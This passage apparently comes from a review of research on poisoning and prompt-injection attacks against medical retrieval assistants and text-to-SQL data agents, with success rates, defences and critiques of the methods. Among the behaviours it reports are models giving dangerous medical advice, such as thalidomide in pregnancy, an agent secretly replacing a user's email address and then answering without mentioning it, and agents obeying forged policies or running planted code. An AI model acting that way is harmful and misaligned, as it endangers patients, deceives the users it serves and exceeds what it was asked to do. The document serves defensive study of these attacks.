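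The detector flags any document that scores higher than 95% of the trusted documents. It caught over 98% of planted documents in tests where a simpler check based on vector length caught fewer than half. It also caught more than 95% of documents made with the *PoisonedRAG* method. With Contriever, the simpler check did about as well as the detector.

However, the threshold is designed to flag one in twenty trusted documents as well. If the detector flagged genuine PubMed abstracts at the same rate, it would flag about 100,000 of the two million in the sample, and reviewers would have to find a handful of planted ones among them. The defender also has to know in advance which questions matter. Xian and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows about the detector and writes documents to evade it.

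### One false document against the medical consensus

Promptfoo's *Adversarial RAG Context Poisoning*, an entry in a catalogue of AI vulnerabilities, reports that once a model has been given false medical documents, its agreement with established medical knowledge can fall from near 90% to approximately 0%. The figure comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025), which supports it only under particular conditions.

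Amirshahi and colleagues used 49 questions about whether a treatment works, of which 22 were on COVID-19 and 27 on general health, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. The questions came with real web pages and news articles that human assessors had judged helpful or harmful. The researchers added several kinds of machine-written false documents. In the main test, they gave the model only one document, so retrieval played no part. They used a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to judge whether each answer agreed with the medical consensus, and another model's judgements closely matched.

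The table shows the percentage of answers that agreed with the consensus when the user asked a neutral question. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 date from 2025, and Claude 3.5 Haiku from 2024.

| Document given to the model | GPT-4.1, general | GPT-5, general | Claude 3.5 Haiku, general | GPT-4.1, COVID | GPT-5, COVID | Claude 3.5 Haiku, COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 81.6 | 70.4 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
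| Helpful page | 98.2 | 98.7 | 97.4 | 95.3 | 94.8 | 92.8 |
| Harmful page written by people | 37.7 | 43.4 | 36.0 | 70.3 | 80.2 | 66.2 |
| Helpful page with its facts inverted | 34.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 78.8 | 82.9 | 75.7 |
| Machine-written imitation of harmful pages | 6.1 | 6.5 | 2.6 | 39.9 | 59.1 | 35.2 |
| Machine-written from scratch | 4.4 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 19.2 | 31.1 | 20.7 |

The catalogue's claim therefore roughly describes GPT-4.1 on general health questions when its only source is the most effective kind of false document. On COVID questions, the same kind of document left GPT-4.1 agreeing with the consensus about a fifth of the time and GPT-5 nearly a third of the time. Claude 3.5 Haiku's agreement fell almost to zero on general health questions, but it started at 70%.

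The starting figures are rough. GPT-4.1's 88.9% is 24 of 27 answers, and the paper gives a confidence interval of 74% to 100%. The result with false documents comes from 229 documents, but they all concern the same 27 questions, so it is less precise than a result from 229 separate questions would be. Even so, a fall from 24 correct answers in 27 to about one in 23 is far too large to be due to chance.

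Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers made a special effort to train models to resist COVID misinformation. Something about the topic does seem to matter, since differences between the original web pages can't explain the gap for the documents written from scratch. Those were made in the same way for both sets, from the question and a wrong position. But the models may simply have read far more about COVID treatments than about duct tape for warts, and the experiment can't distinguish this explanation from special safety training.

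Rewriting a document with a model did not always make it more persuasive. GPT-4.1 agreed with the consensus on general health questions 38% of the time when given existing harmful pages, and 61% to 63% of the time when given versions reworded by a model. The user's wording also affected the answers when there was no document. GPT-4.1 then agreed with the consensus on 92.5% of questions phrased to lean towards the truth and 66.7% of those phrased to lean against it. With a document written from scratch, it agreed 1.7% of the time for both phrasings.

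### Good evidence in the same context

An assistant normally reads several documents at once, and its answers change considerably when some of them are right. Amirshahi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one helpful document and one written from scratch to mislead. On general health questions that leaned towards the truth, agreement rose from 1.7% to 39.1% when the helpful document came first and to 45.0% when it came second, so the order made little difference.

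Other tests used sets of ten passages. When eight were helpful and two were false, GPT-4.1's answers matched the consensus on every general health question phrased neutrally or in favour of the truth. When eight were false and two were helpful, its answers matched the consensus about 4% of the time with the most effective false documents, even when the question was phrased in favour of the truth.

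In *PoisonedRAG*, by contrast, one poisoned passage among five determined the answer about half the time. The results probably differ because of the other passages. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary search results often don't support the correct answer at all, whereas Amirshahi and colleagues chose passages that clearly supported it. A medical assistant is therefore more vulnerable on niche treatments that only one or two pages discuss than on questions its library covers thoroughly.

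In another test, a ranking program chose the ten passages itself. More than 90% of them were machine-written false documents, and GPT-4.1's agreement on neutral questions fell to 13.0% for general health and 24.9% for COVID. Amirshahi and colleagues take this as evidence that retrieval is the weak point. But their collection held six false versions of every helpful document, so false documents made up 77% of the general health collection and 79% of the COVID one, which would not be true of a real medical library. The percentages in these tests also appear to be based on 23 and 16 questions, so 13.0% would be three answers.

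### Changing an X-ray report without writing anything absurd

Medical libraries also hold images. An assistant reading a new chest X-ray can find the most similar X-ray in its library and give the model the radiologist's report on the matching X-ray. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) poisoned such libraries without knowing which images users would submit.

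They altered both parts of an entry. Changes to the image, too small for a person to notice, made it resemble a common type of image in the library, which raised its chance of retrieval for many different patients. This works because chest X-rays look so much alike to a retriever. Changes to the report kept its professional style and altered one of three things:

- severity, for example by describing an urgent finding as a long-standing one
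- diagnosis, by naming another disease that produces a similar picture and is about as common
- recommendation, for example by changing an immediate scan to a check-up in six months

The attackers could also change each of these in the opposite direction to make a healthy patient look ill. They added 40 entries to each library, less than 1% of its contents.

Yang and colleagues tested five models on two collections of chest X-rays and three of tissue samples. The table gives the results for GPT-5, the strongest of the five on most tasks. A score of 0 is what guessing would achieve, and 100 is perfect. On a yes/no question, a score of 50 therefore means that 75% of answers were right. The figures for the poisoned library are averages across two retrievers.

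| Task | No library | Clean library | Poisoned library | Poisoned entry fetched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (IU-XRay), yes/no | 88.3 | 93.9 | 92.8 | 87.4 |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC), yes/no | 61.3 | 73.2 | 65.1 | 50.0 |
| Chest X-rays (IU-XRay), multiple choice | 84.4 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 76.3 |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC), multiple choice | 74.7 | 81.2 | 71.3 | 44.4 |
| Bowel tissue types (CRC100k) | 45.4 | 92.0 | 73.0 | 0.0 |
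| Bowel polyps (MHIST) | 31.4 | 69.2 | 48.8 | 30.0 |
| Breast cancer spread (PCam) | 13.1 | 37.2 | 32.0 | 1.0 |

Yang and colleagues report an average loss of 8.78% across all models and tasks. This modest figure averages over every request, including the majority for which the assistant received a genuine entry. With one retriever on IU-XRay, a poisoned entry came first for about a third of requests. Scores are much lower in the last column, which covers only requests for which the retriever fetched a poisoned entry.

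GPT-5 seems to have relied on the library most where its unaided performance was weakest. It answered yes/no questions about the IU-XRay images well without the library, and with a poisoned entry it did about as well as it had without one. On the bowel tissue images, it scored 45 without the library and twice that with a clean one, but a poisoned entry reduced its score to the level of guessing. Poisoning may do the most harm to assistants whose users benefit greatly from the library.

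The last two columns need careful reading because the requests that fetched a poisoned entry may already have been harder than average, and there are no scores for those requests with a clean library. Yang and colleagues partly addressed this concern in a separate test. When they kept the altered images but restored the original reports, the models' performance recovered, so the false text did cause damage.

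The assistants also wrote full X-ray reports. GPT-5's score for factual consistency on IU-XRay fell from 84.9 with the clean library to an average of 80.6 with the poisoned one. Other language models scored each report by comparing it with the real one. No radiologist judged whether the errors would have changed a patient's treatment.

### Filters and human readers

Yang and colleagues tested seven filters on the IU-XRay library. The filters checked for unusual images, unusual text, images that didn't match their reports, awkward language, and suspiciously high or low search scores. With no filter, at least one poisoned entry appeared in the top five results for 75.9% of requests. Five filters left that figure above 72%. Removing high-scoring results lowered it to 70.4%, and comparing images with their reports lowered it to 57.9%.

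The paper describes the attack as robust to all of the filters. That is fair for most of them, but comparing images with reports removed nearly a quarter of the successful retrievals, which is useful if it doesn't also discard many genuine entries. The tests did not measure how many genuine entries were discarded or whether the filters led to better answers.

Two doctoral students in medicine tried to pick out altered reports from a pool of 200. Yang and colleagues graded them by F1 score, which combines the share of altered reports they found with the share of reports they flagged that were in fact altered. The average score was 0.087 when two of the 200 reports were altered and 0.486 when 20 were.

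These scores may make the students' performance look worse than it was, because a few false alarms sharply lower the score when there are only two altered reports to find. Someone who found both but also flagged 42 genuine reports would score 0.087. The result is still discouraging for a hospital that hopes to clean its library by hand, because a reader who raises 42 false alarms in 200 reports would raise thousands in a real archive. But it doesn't show that the students missed the altered reports, and two students don't represent experienced radiologists.

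### Why ambiguity helps the attacker

A model can reject a false statement only if something else it knows counts strongly against it. Suppose a model treats a retrieved report as one more piece of evidence. Its belief should then follow the usual rule for updating odds:

odds after reading = odds before reading × strength of the report as evidence

Take an X-ray that could show either pneumonia or fluid on the lungs, and suppose that the image alone makes pneumonia 60% likely. A poisoned report says fluid, and the model treats such reports as favouring fluid by four to one. The odds of pneumonia go from 1.5 to 0.375, which is a probability of 27%, and the diagnosis flips. Now suppose the image makes pneumonia 99% likely. The same report lowers this only to 96%, and the model keeps the right answer. (Language models don't necessarily calculate in this way, and the numbers are invented.)

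The attack works best when the honest answer is uncertain. Words such as "moderate" and "severe" have no sharp boundary, so a fact-checker has no single false statement to look up. The altered report is also internally consistent, since its findings support its conclusion.

Yang and colleagues argue that models often correct obvious medical errors, so they designed their attack to use subtle ones. Their experiments support this claim only indirectly. Their attack did more damage on most tasks than one adapted from general question answering, but the two attacks used very different text, so subtlety may not be the reason. A cleaner test would insert an obvious error and a subtle one into the same report and make sure that the model received both equally often.

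The results of Amirshahi and colleagues also complicate the argument. Their most effective documents directly contradicted the medical consensus, and the models' answers to general health questions nearly always followed them. A plain falsehood evidently works when the model learned little about the topic in training or when nothing else in the context contradicts it. The models were misled less often on COVID, which fits this explanation. So ambiguity helps an attacker on topics the model learned well, but it may hardly be necessary on obscure ones.

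### False details in the patient's notes

The model has even less to check patient notes against. Its training data may cover kidney disease in depth, but its only information about a particular patient's kidneys comes from the notes. The notes are also usually in the context from the start, so the model will almost certainly process any false detail in them, and the risk depends almost entirely on whether it treats that detail as true.

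In 2025, Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai gave AI chatbots simulated cases containing an invented medical term to see whether they would question it. Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) reports that, without safeguards, the models produced false information in up to 83% of cases. They often elaborated on the invented term as though it were real. The 83% is the top of the range, so it shouldn't be read as a typical rate.

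A short warning in the request that some of the information might be wrong lowered the rate but did not bring it to zero. The warning supplied no medical knowledge, so the models must sometimes have been able to doubt the term but not done so without it. Such a warning would probably help less against the kind of change Yang and colleagues made, though neither study tested this. A suspicious reader can notice that an invented disease has no literature behind it, but would see nothing strange in a report that says "moderate" where the radiologist wrote "severe".

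With invented terms, as with invented package names, the baseline rate is hardly an issue.

*Mapping LLM Susceptibility to Medical Misinformation Across Clinical Notes and Social Media*, a later Mount Sinai study published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, used more realistic material, including hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation. The hospital's announcement of the study appears in Genetic Literacy Project's *AI medical advice* (2026). EMARKETER's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios* reports that the nine models compared accepted the misinformation in 32% of the original prompts. The rate varied with the model and the source of the text.

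One altered discharge note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk for their symptoms. Several models treated this as routine advice. Cold milk sounds harmless, and many people believe it soothes the stomach, but a bleeding patient might drink it and not seek help.

The 32% is the share of misleading prompts that a model accepted. It doesn't measure how often real discharge notes contain such errors. Some do even without an attacker, because tired staff copy old text or choose the wrong item from a menu. An assistant that repeats a planted recommendation will probably repeat an accidental one too.

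### Instructions that enter during a consultation

Unlike the false details described so far, prompt injection gives the model instructions. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on Vision Language Models in Oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) found that instructions hidden in medical images could lead models to give harmful answers. The models dated from 2024 and developers have since replaced them, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

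*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*, December 2025) examined conversations between patients and chatbots. *Medical LLMs Exposed to Prompt Injection Risks*, an article on HealthManagement.org, describes the design. The researchers ran 216 scripted conversations with three small commercial models. The conversations covered 12 medical scenarios, including food supplements, opioid prescriptions and drugs that are dangerous in pregnancy. Five clinicians agreed on whether the harm in each scenario would be moderate, high or extremely high. Each conversation had six turns, from the patient's first complaint to a recommendation and follow-up advice.

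Scimex's *AI chatbot health advice is vulnerable to deliberately malicious prompts* reports that the attack's success rate was 94.4% in scenarios of moderate or high harm and 91.7% in those of extremely high harm. Other accounts give 94.4% as the rate for all scenarios together. Under either interpretation, the models gave dangerous advice almost as often when the possible harm was extreme. One of the extreme cases was a recommendation that pregnant women take thalidomide, which can cause severe birth defects.

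In this study, malicious text reaches the model without the patient's knowledge through compromised software, such as a plug-in, a retrieval system, or a program that passes messages between the patient and the model. The text could include fabricated clinical evidence or reasoning. An attacker in this position does not need to compete for a place in the search results, so the percentages measure how often a model follows malicious text it has already received. They provide little information about poisoned medical libraries, and should be compared with the second factor in the formula and with the experiments in which Amirshahi and colleagues gave the model a single false document.

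The attacker also needs different access. An attacker who plants a document in a public library can wait for many hospitals to copy it, but one who alters messages in transit has to compromise a particular piece of software. That attacker can then change every conversation that passes through the software, even if the library has been cleaned and the model's training data is sound.

The researchers also tried the attack on three larger models, again with drugs that are unsuitable in pregnancy. A news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, gives success rates of 100% for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 80% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which were among the leading models of 2025. A rate of 80% could come from as few as five attempts, so the difference between the models may be due to chance. The results suggest that the vulnerability is not limited to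 small, cheap models.

### From a wrong answer to a patient

All these studies judged text that a model wrote. A patient comes to harm only if further things happen:

P(patient harmed) = P(harmful output) × P(someone acts on it) × P(harm, given the action)

The simulations estimate at most the first factor, and only for cases that the researchers chose because they contained something false. The other two depend on the people involved. A clinician may trust the assistant or check it, a pharmacist may refuse to dispense a drug, and a second scan may reveal the mistake. A patient alone with a chatbot has fewer of these protections, so the same rate of bad advice could do more harm than on a ward.

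Success rates also count all mistakes equally, however serious they are. Amirshahi and colleagues count a wrong answer about duct tape for warts the same as a wrong answer about a serious illness. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, a missed collapsed lung would lower the scores as much as an unnecessary follow-up scan. The *JAMA Network Open* study did rank its scenarios by harm, but no patients took part, so the ranking only describes how bad the outcome would be if a patient followed the advice.

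Simulated cases are tidier than real ones, so experiments that use them could overestimate or underestimate the harm. An exam question gives the relevant facts once and has one correct answer. Real notes run to many pages, written by different people, and sometimes contradict each other. A model could detect a false entry because it conflicts with a long record of earlier measurements, or it could treat the entry as an update on the patient's condition. Agents that query hospital databases work with records like these, and they may carry an error into their next step before any clinician sees it.

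## Experiments on text-to-SQL systems and data agents

Text-to-SQL systems and data agents often run their code before anyone has looked at it.

### What the assistant reads

Besides the question, such a system reads material from several sources, and different people can change each of them.

| Material | Who can usually change it | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Table and column names, with their comments | Database administrators and data engineers | Before writing a query |
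| Sample rows | Anyone whose entries the table stores, such as customers | Before writing a query |
| Past questions with the queries that answered them | Analysts, or users whose sessions the system saves | Before writing a query |
| Query results | Anyone whose entries the table stores | After each query |
| Uploaded files and policy documents | Colleagues and outside suppliers | When the agent opens them |

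Attackers can reach the model through query results, a route that is easy to overlook. The system returns the results to the model so that it can write a reply, and a data agent also uses them to plan its next query. A sentence that a customer typed into a web form can therefore reach the model even when the query is correct.

Manipulating this material can lead to a harmful query or a wrong one. A harmful query deletes or changes records, or reveals data that the user has no right to see. A wrong query runs normally and uses only permitted data, but returns a false figure. A database with well-chosen permissions can refuse many harmful queries because it records who may read or change what. Those permissions can't catch a wrong query, because they don't specify how a figure such as revenue should be calculated.

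Wrong queries are also common when nobody is attacking. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, give the example of a query that calculates a defect rate of 37 in 1,000. Some databases round down to a whole number when they divide one whole number by another, so the query returns 0, while the same calculation in Python returns 0.037. A factory manager who saw only the 0 would conclude that there were no defects.

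### Prompt-to-SQL injection in 2023

Early work focused on harmful queries. In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2025) built a job-board website with a chatbot and attacked it. They did the work in 2023 with models that are now obsolete, and a software engineering conference published it in 2025 under a new title.

The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and LangChain, a library that connects language models to other software. LangChain gave the model the table definitions and the user's question. The model wrote a query, the database ran it, and the model turned the results into a reply. The chatbot's database account could read and change everything, so the model was the only safeguard.

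Pedro and colleagues call attacks prompt-to-SQL injection when the model, not the attacker, writes the malicious query, sometimes from a request in plain English. They tried seven attacks, 30 times each, on a version of the chatbot that ran one query per question and on an agent that could run several. The table's last column lists which of their four defences stopped each attack.

| Attack | One query per question | Agent | Defences that stopped it |
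|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | 100% | 100% | Permissions |
| Change a record | 100% | 100% | Permissions |
| Read out a whole table | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting, preloading |
| Delete a table despite a written ban | 100% | 100% | Permissions |
| Read another user's data despite a written ban | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting, preloading |
| Plant text that gives other users a false answer | 100% | 60% | Second model |
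| Plant text that changes another user's record | Not possible | 100% | Permissions, second model |

In the first five attacks, the attacker talked to the chatbot directly. The researchers had added two bans to the model's instructions, and the attacker bypassed both in every attempt.

Only the last two attacks involved a manipulated knowledge source. To give users a false answer, the attacker posted a job advert whose description contained an instruction to report that there were no jobs. When another user asked about openings, the model wrote a correct query and the database returned every advert, but the chatbot replied that there were none. An audit of the queries would have found nothing wrong, since the error arose only when the model read the results. The agent was harder to mislead, and in the failed attempts it either left out the planted advert or listed it with the rest.

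The other planted advert led the agent to replace another user's email address with the attacker's, which would let the attacker take over the account. The agent then ran the query the user had asked for and answered without mentioning the change. This attack takes at least two queries, so it could not work on the simpler chatbot.

Pedro and colleagues repeated the attacks on other models of the time. Five models, including GPT-3.5, were reliable enough to run both kinds of chatbot, and nearly all the attacks worked on all five. The main exception was the email attack. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the address but then either revealed the attack in their reply or repeated the change endlessly. The results table records a failure on GPT-4, but the text contradicts itself about which attack failed.

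The four defences work at different points:

- Permissions: the chatbot connects through a database account that can only read.
- Query rewriting: a program wraps each query so that it sees only the rows belonging to the current user.
- Preloading: the system puts the user's own data into the context at the start, so that the model has no need to query for it.
- Second model: another language model inspects the query results for planted instructions before the main model sees them.

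The researchers tested the defences on an existing online-shop program, which they filled with about 212,000 books and two million reviews. Together, the defences stopped all seven attacks. Query rewriting took about two milliseconds per query. The second model took about 0.4 seconds, which made replies 8% to 20% slower.

Permissions and query rewriting don't depend on a model's judgement, so an attacker can't disable them with a prompt. But neither stopped the false answer about jobs, because the chatbot is meant to read job adverts. Only the second model stopped that attack, and Pedro and colleagues call it a partial solution because an attacker could try to fool it too. They gave it examples of possible attacks, then tested it on the attacks they had already written. They did not report how often it raised false alarms. It looked for instructions, so it would probably have missed a false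 statement about the data.

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian), a follow-up from August 2026, places prompt-to-SQL injection in a family of eight attacks on websites that use language models. In each, an attacker influences the model's output, and an older component, such as a database or a program that runs system commands, accepts that output unchecked. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian argue that the weakness usually lies in that component rather than in the model, which supports putting the strictest controls at the database. Their experiment covers a different attack in the family, in which a server fetches addresses it shouldn't, so it adds no measurements for SQL.

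### Fourteen attacks on six data agents

*Data Agents Under Attack* (June 2026) is a much broader test, covering wrong answers as well as harmful actions. Wang and colleagues attacked four open-source agents (DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA) and two commercial ones, Databricks Genie Code and the conversational agent in Google's BigQuery. DeepAnalyze has its own small model with 8 billion parameters. The other three open-source agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open model from late 2025.

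The fourteen techniques had three goals. Hijacking attacks were meant to make the agent do something forbidden, such as run planted code or disclose protected records. Misleading attacks were meant to make it return a false result, and draining attacks to waste computing time.

In seven of the techniques, the attacker planted material in tables or files that the agent would later read. In the other seven, including all the draining attacks, the attacker was a user who typed the requests, so those results are of little use in judging the risk from manipulated knowledge sources.

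A language model wrote five versions of each attack from descriptions of the techniques and adapted every version to five company databases, which gave 25 attempts per technique and system. The researchers fixed the attacks before testing, so they couldn't adjust them to whatever worked. BigQuery runs only SQL, so the researchers didn't test three of the techniques on it.

### A file that changes the definition of revenue

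In one of their examples, an analyst asks an agent for total revenue. The comment on the revenue column says to use the amounts as stored, but an attacker has added a file to the company's documents that says to multiply all revenue by 1.5. The agent has no rule about which source takes precedence, and it follows the file.

Suppose the stored amounts total $4.0 million (the dollar figures are invented). The agent multiplies this total by 1.5 and reports $6.0 million. Database permissions don't prevent this, because the query only reads a column that the analyst is allowed to read.

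Some of the usual checks wouldn't help either. If the agent also applies the rule to last year's revenue, the growth rate and each region's share of sales stay the same. But with costs of $3.5 million, reported profit rises from $0.5 million to $2.5 million, five times the true amount.

To decide whether a misleading attack had succeeded, Wang and colleagues compared the agent's figure with the one the attacker wanted:

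relative error = |reported figure − attacker's figure| / attacker's figure

An attack succeeded if the relative error was 10% or less. In the revenue example, any answer from $5.4 million to $6.6 million counts as a success. The correct answer of $4.0 million has a relative error of 33%, so it doesn't count.

This test misses some of the damage. An agent that applied the rule to only half the sales would report $5.0 million, which is 25% too high, but the test would not count this error because the result is too far from the attacker's figure.

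The test also counts a correct answer as a successful attack if the attacker's figure is within about 10% of the true one. Some attacks used planted instructions to cap unusually large values, presented as normal statistical practice. A cap that affects only a few rows might hardly change a total. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the agents came within 10% of the attacker's figure when nothing had been planted, so there is no baseline rate to subtract.

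When false rules in planted files succeeded against the open-source agents, most of the results closely matched the attacker's figure. With a stricter cut-off of 1%, the attack still succeeded in all 25 attempts on DeepAnalyze, while its success rate fell from 52% to 44% on DB-GPT and from 16% to 4% on LAMBDA. The paper does not report results at stricter cut-offs for the two commercial services.

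### Refusing orders and accepting false rules

The table shows the share of attempts in which each misleading attack succeeded, using the 10% cut-off.

| What the attacker planted | Databricks | BigQuery | DeepAnalyze | DB-GPT | LAMBDA | DataInterpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False facts or rules in schema comments, descriptions or analysts' notes | 24% | 8% | 40% | 16% | 8% | 0% |
| False content in a file that the agent converts and adds to the data | 44% | Not tested | 76% | 20% | 24% | 8% |
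| A false rule in a document that conflicts with the database | 80% | 84% | 100% | 52% | 16% | 0% |
| A forged policy that looks newer or more complete than the real one | 80% | 88% | 68% | 36% | 44% | 8% |

The Databricks agent accepted a misleading document or a forged policy in 80% of attempts, but it resisted hijacking far better. Only one of the 150 hijacking attempts succeeded, so one of the six techniques worked 4% of the time and the others never worked. In many of the failed attempts, the agent cited the security or product policy that it had to follow.

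The likely reason is that a security policy helps against only one of the two kinds of attack. A policy that forbids running unknown code or exporting customer records gives the agent grounds to refuse. But a request for revenue is legitimate, and the policy presumably doesn't define revenue, so strict rules about forbidden actions don't help the agent decide which definition to use.

BigQuery was easier to hijack, with 18 of 125 attempts succeeding across the five techniques that applied to it. When the attempt involved planted database code, BigQuery ran the code 24% of the time. Neither commercial service accepted planted claims that the user had wider access rights, but the open-source agents accepted them in 24% to 56% of attempts.

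The results for BigQuery assume that the poison has already reached the model. Wang and colleagues gave the agent the misleading documents as plain text, bypassing the step in which it normally extracts text from files. The 84% and 88% therefore roughly estimate the second factor in the formula, the chance that the model follows poison it has read. A company whose agent seldom opens such files would see fewer wrong answers.

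Retrieval also seems to explain why false notes in comments and description fields did less damage. Wang and colleagues found that agents often don't look at these fields during an ordinary analysis. The low rates of 24% and 8% may not apply to simpler text-to-SQL systems that put every comment into the context, because the experiment didn't measure how often a model follows a comment it has read.

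It is also debatable whether following the planted document is always a mistake by the agent. In most companies a newer policy replaces an older one, and a finance department memo may well override a years-old column comment. A new analyst with the same two documents might make the same choice. A careful analyst would mention the conflict, though, and an agent that did so would give the user a chance to catch the error. The scoring compares only the reported figure with the attacker's, so an agent that gave the inflated number with a warning would presumably still count as misled.

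Wang and colleagues recommend that companies state which sources take precedence and that agents track where each piece of evidence came from. They didn't test either measure.

### Low rates from agents that did little

DataInterpreter looks the safest of the six agents in the table, but it often failed to connect to the database and reported 0, which left attackers no total to inflate. When it did run planted material, the effects were severe. In 9% of hijacking attempts, the highest share among the open-source agents, the attack reached the host computer, the network or files outside the agent's workspace. DB-GPT runs its code inside an isolated container, and no attack on it got beyond the container.

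This makes it difficult to compare the agents in general. A commercial product that opens every relevant file and uses its contents is working well, but it will be more exposed to a planted file than a product that ignores files. LAMBDA's 16% could result from assessing sources well or from tending not to read them. To separate susceptibility to attack from ordinary use of files, the researchers would have needed to measure how often each agent answered the same questions correctly without an attack.

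The number of attempts is also small. Twenty successes in 25 attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 59% to 93%, so the difference between Databricks at 80% and BigQuery at 84% and 88% could easily be due to chance. Even that range may be too narrow, because the 25 attempts are variations on five versions of an attack. On Databricks, however, hijacking succeeded in one of 150 attempts, while misleading documents and forged policies succeeded in 40 of 50, and that gap is too large for chance to explain.

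Resource-draining attacks also worked on some systems. On Databricks, requests that sent the agent into endless searches succeeded in 76% and 80% of attempts. An attempt counted as a success if it used at least five times the normal time or computing resources. On LAMBDA, one request combined two tables of 13.8 million rows each and froze the agent for half an hour.

### Changing the model

To test how much the results depend on the model, Wang and colleagues kept the DB-GPT software and replaced DeepSeek-V3.2 with three other models from late 2025 and early 2026. They ran all 350 attacks on each model.

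| Attack | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False facts or rules in comments, descriptions or notes | 16% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| False content in a converted file | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| False rule in a document that conflicts with the database | 52% | 12% | 12% | 8% |
| Forged policy | 36% | 44% | 28% | 28% |
| Planted database code | 24% | 44% | 48% | 24% |
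| All 14 techniques | 36% | 18% | 17% | 17% |

Each of the three replacement models roughly halved the number of successful attacks, from 126 of 350 to between 58 and 64. These totals, in the last row of the table, combine rates that the paper reports separately. The paper concludes that changing the model redistributes the risk and doesn't remove it, which is true but understates the improvement.

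The replacement models were much better at rejecting a false rule that conflicted with the database, which suggests that a model can unlearn this kind of trust. But both Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 ran planted database code about twice as often as DeepSeek did. Sonnet 4.6 also followed forged policies slightly more often than DeepSeek, though this difference could easily be chance, because with 25 attempts per cell, a gap of eight percentage points is only two attempts.

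The converted files misled each of the four models in exactly 5 of 25 attempts. This match could mean that one version of the attack worked on every database with every model, or that some of the attackers' figures were close to the true ones. With DeepSeek, the agent's answer was within 1% of the attacker's figure in only two of the five successes. In the other three, the agent may have followed the file loosely or reported a correct figure that happened to be close to the attacker's.

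These results make the 80% on Databricks harder to explain, since DB-GPT with Sonnet 4.6 followed a misleading document in only 12% of attempts. The paper doesn't identify the models behind the commercial services, so the difference could come from the model, how the software presents documents to it, or how often the agent opens them. Whatever the cause, a company can't estimate its risk just from knowing which model it uses.

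All these attacks work through what a model reads. Attackers can also hide a fault in a text-to-SQL model during its training.

### Accurate descriptions that break a query

The attacks above depend on false statements or planted instructions. Two other studies found that edits to a database's documentation that were meant to be accurate could also alter the answer.

In *Beyond Static Rules*, a separate team (Wang, Chi and colleagues, 2026) searched automatically for harmless-looking changes that make text-to-SQL models fail. They began with questions from BIRD, a public test set built on realistic databases, and kept only those the model being tested had already answered correctly. For Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model from 2025, that left 823 questions. Another model then rewrote the column descriptions, the explanations of what values mean and the sample values, but left the table and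 column names unchanged. A checking model rejected any rewrite that would have changed the correct answer.

When the rewrites affected columns that the correct query used, the search found one that broke the query for 51% of the questions. When they affected only columns that the correct query did *not* use, the search still found one for 48%. Rewording the question itself broke the query for 74%.

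These percentages are much higher than the failure rate to expect from an ordinary edit, such as a database engineer tidying up a comment once, because they come from a search that tried repeatedly. For every question, the search made up to three attempts in each of three rounds, used past failures to guide new attempts, and stopped as soon as one worked. It needed about nine attempts for each distinct failure when it changed relevant columns and about eleven when it changed irrelevant ones.

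Some of the recorded failures may be reasonable queries that were marked wrong because a rewrite had changed the description's meaning. GPT-5.1 re-examined a sample of rewrites that the checking model had accepted, and agreed with it on 87% of those involving relevant columns. Rewrites that changed the meaning are probably more common among the recorded failures than among the rewrites in general. The problem is smaller for irrelevant columns, where agreement was 96%.

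Chance is a more serious concern. Language models don't always give the same answer twice, and the study apparently ran them with their usual degree of randomness. Suppose a model gets a question wrong 5% of the time even when nothing has changed. The chance of at least one error in nine attempts is then

1 − 0.95⁹ = 0.37

The search would record a failure for 37% of questions even if the rewrites had no effect. The 5% is an assumption, but the calculation shows why the experiment needed a control in which the model answered the original question several more times. Without one, it is unclear how much of the 48% for irrelevant columns came from the rewrites.

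Indirect evidence suggests that some of the failures weren't random. A search guided by past failures broke more queries than one using a fixed list of known weaknesses. For Gemma-3, the rates were 84% and 54% when both searches could change any part of the input. However, the paper also reports 54% for the guided search after a single round, so part of its advantage may have come from making more attempts.

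If the effect is real, fact-checking can only partly protect a database. An attacker could find an accurate but misleading description by trial and error, and it would pass review. The study doesn't show that this attacker would have as much control as one who plants a false rule, because it measured only whether the answer became wrong and didn't test whether an attacker could produce a particular wrong figure.

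In the same experiments, baseline accuracy on the original BIRD questions was 54% for Gemma-3 and 65% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. For an analyst using models of that generation on a difficult database, ordinary mistakes were a greater risk than a rare attack.

### When better documentation produces more false answers

A wrong figure does less harm if the system flags it as uncertain. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Amin, 2026) describes a case in which a single accurate sentence seems to have stopped the system from doing so.

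Amin compared ways to answer questions about 167,050 US company filings, including a text-to-SQL system running on DeepSeek V4 Flash. The database stored company names in lower case and without endings such as "Inc.", but the description of the tables didn't mention this. Amin added a sentence explaining it for all the systems and left the questions, the scoring and the rest of the software unchanged.

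The text-to-SQL system had refused many questions that required several steps, such as finding every company where a named person was a director and then summarising the risks those companies had reported. With the new sentence, it began to answer them, but none of its 15 attempts passed, and in six of them it confidently stated something false.

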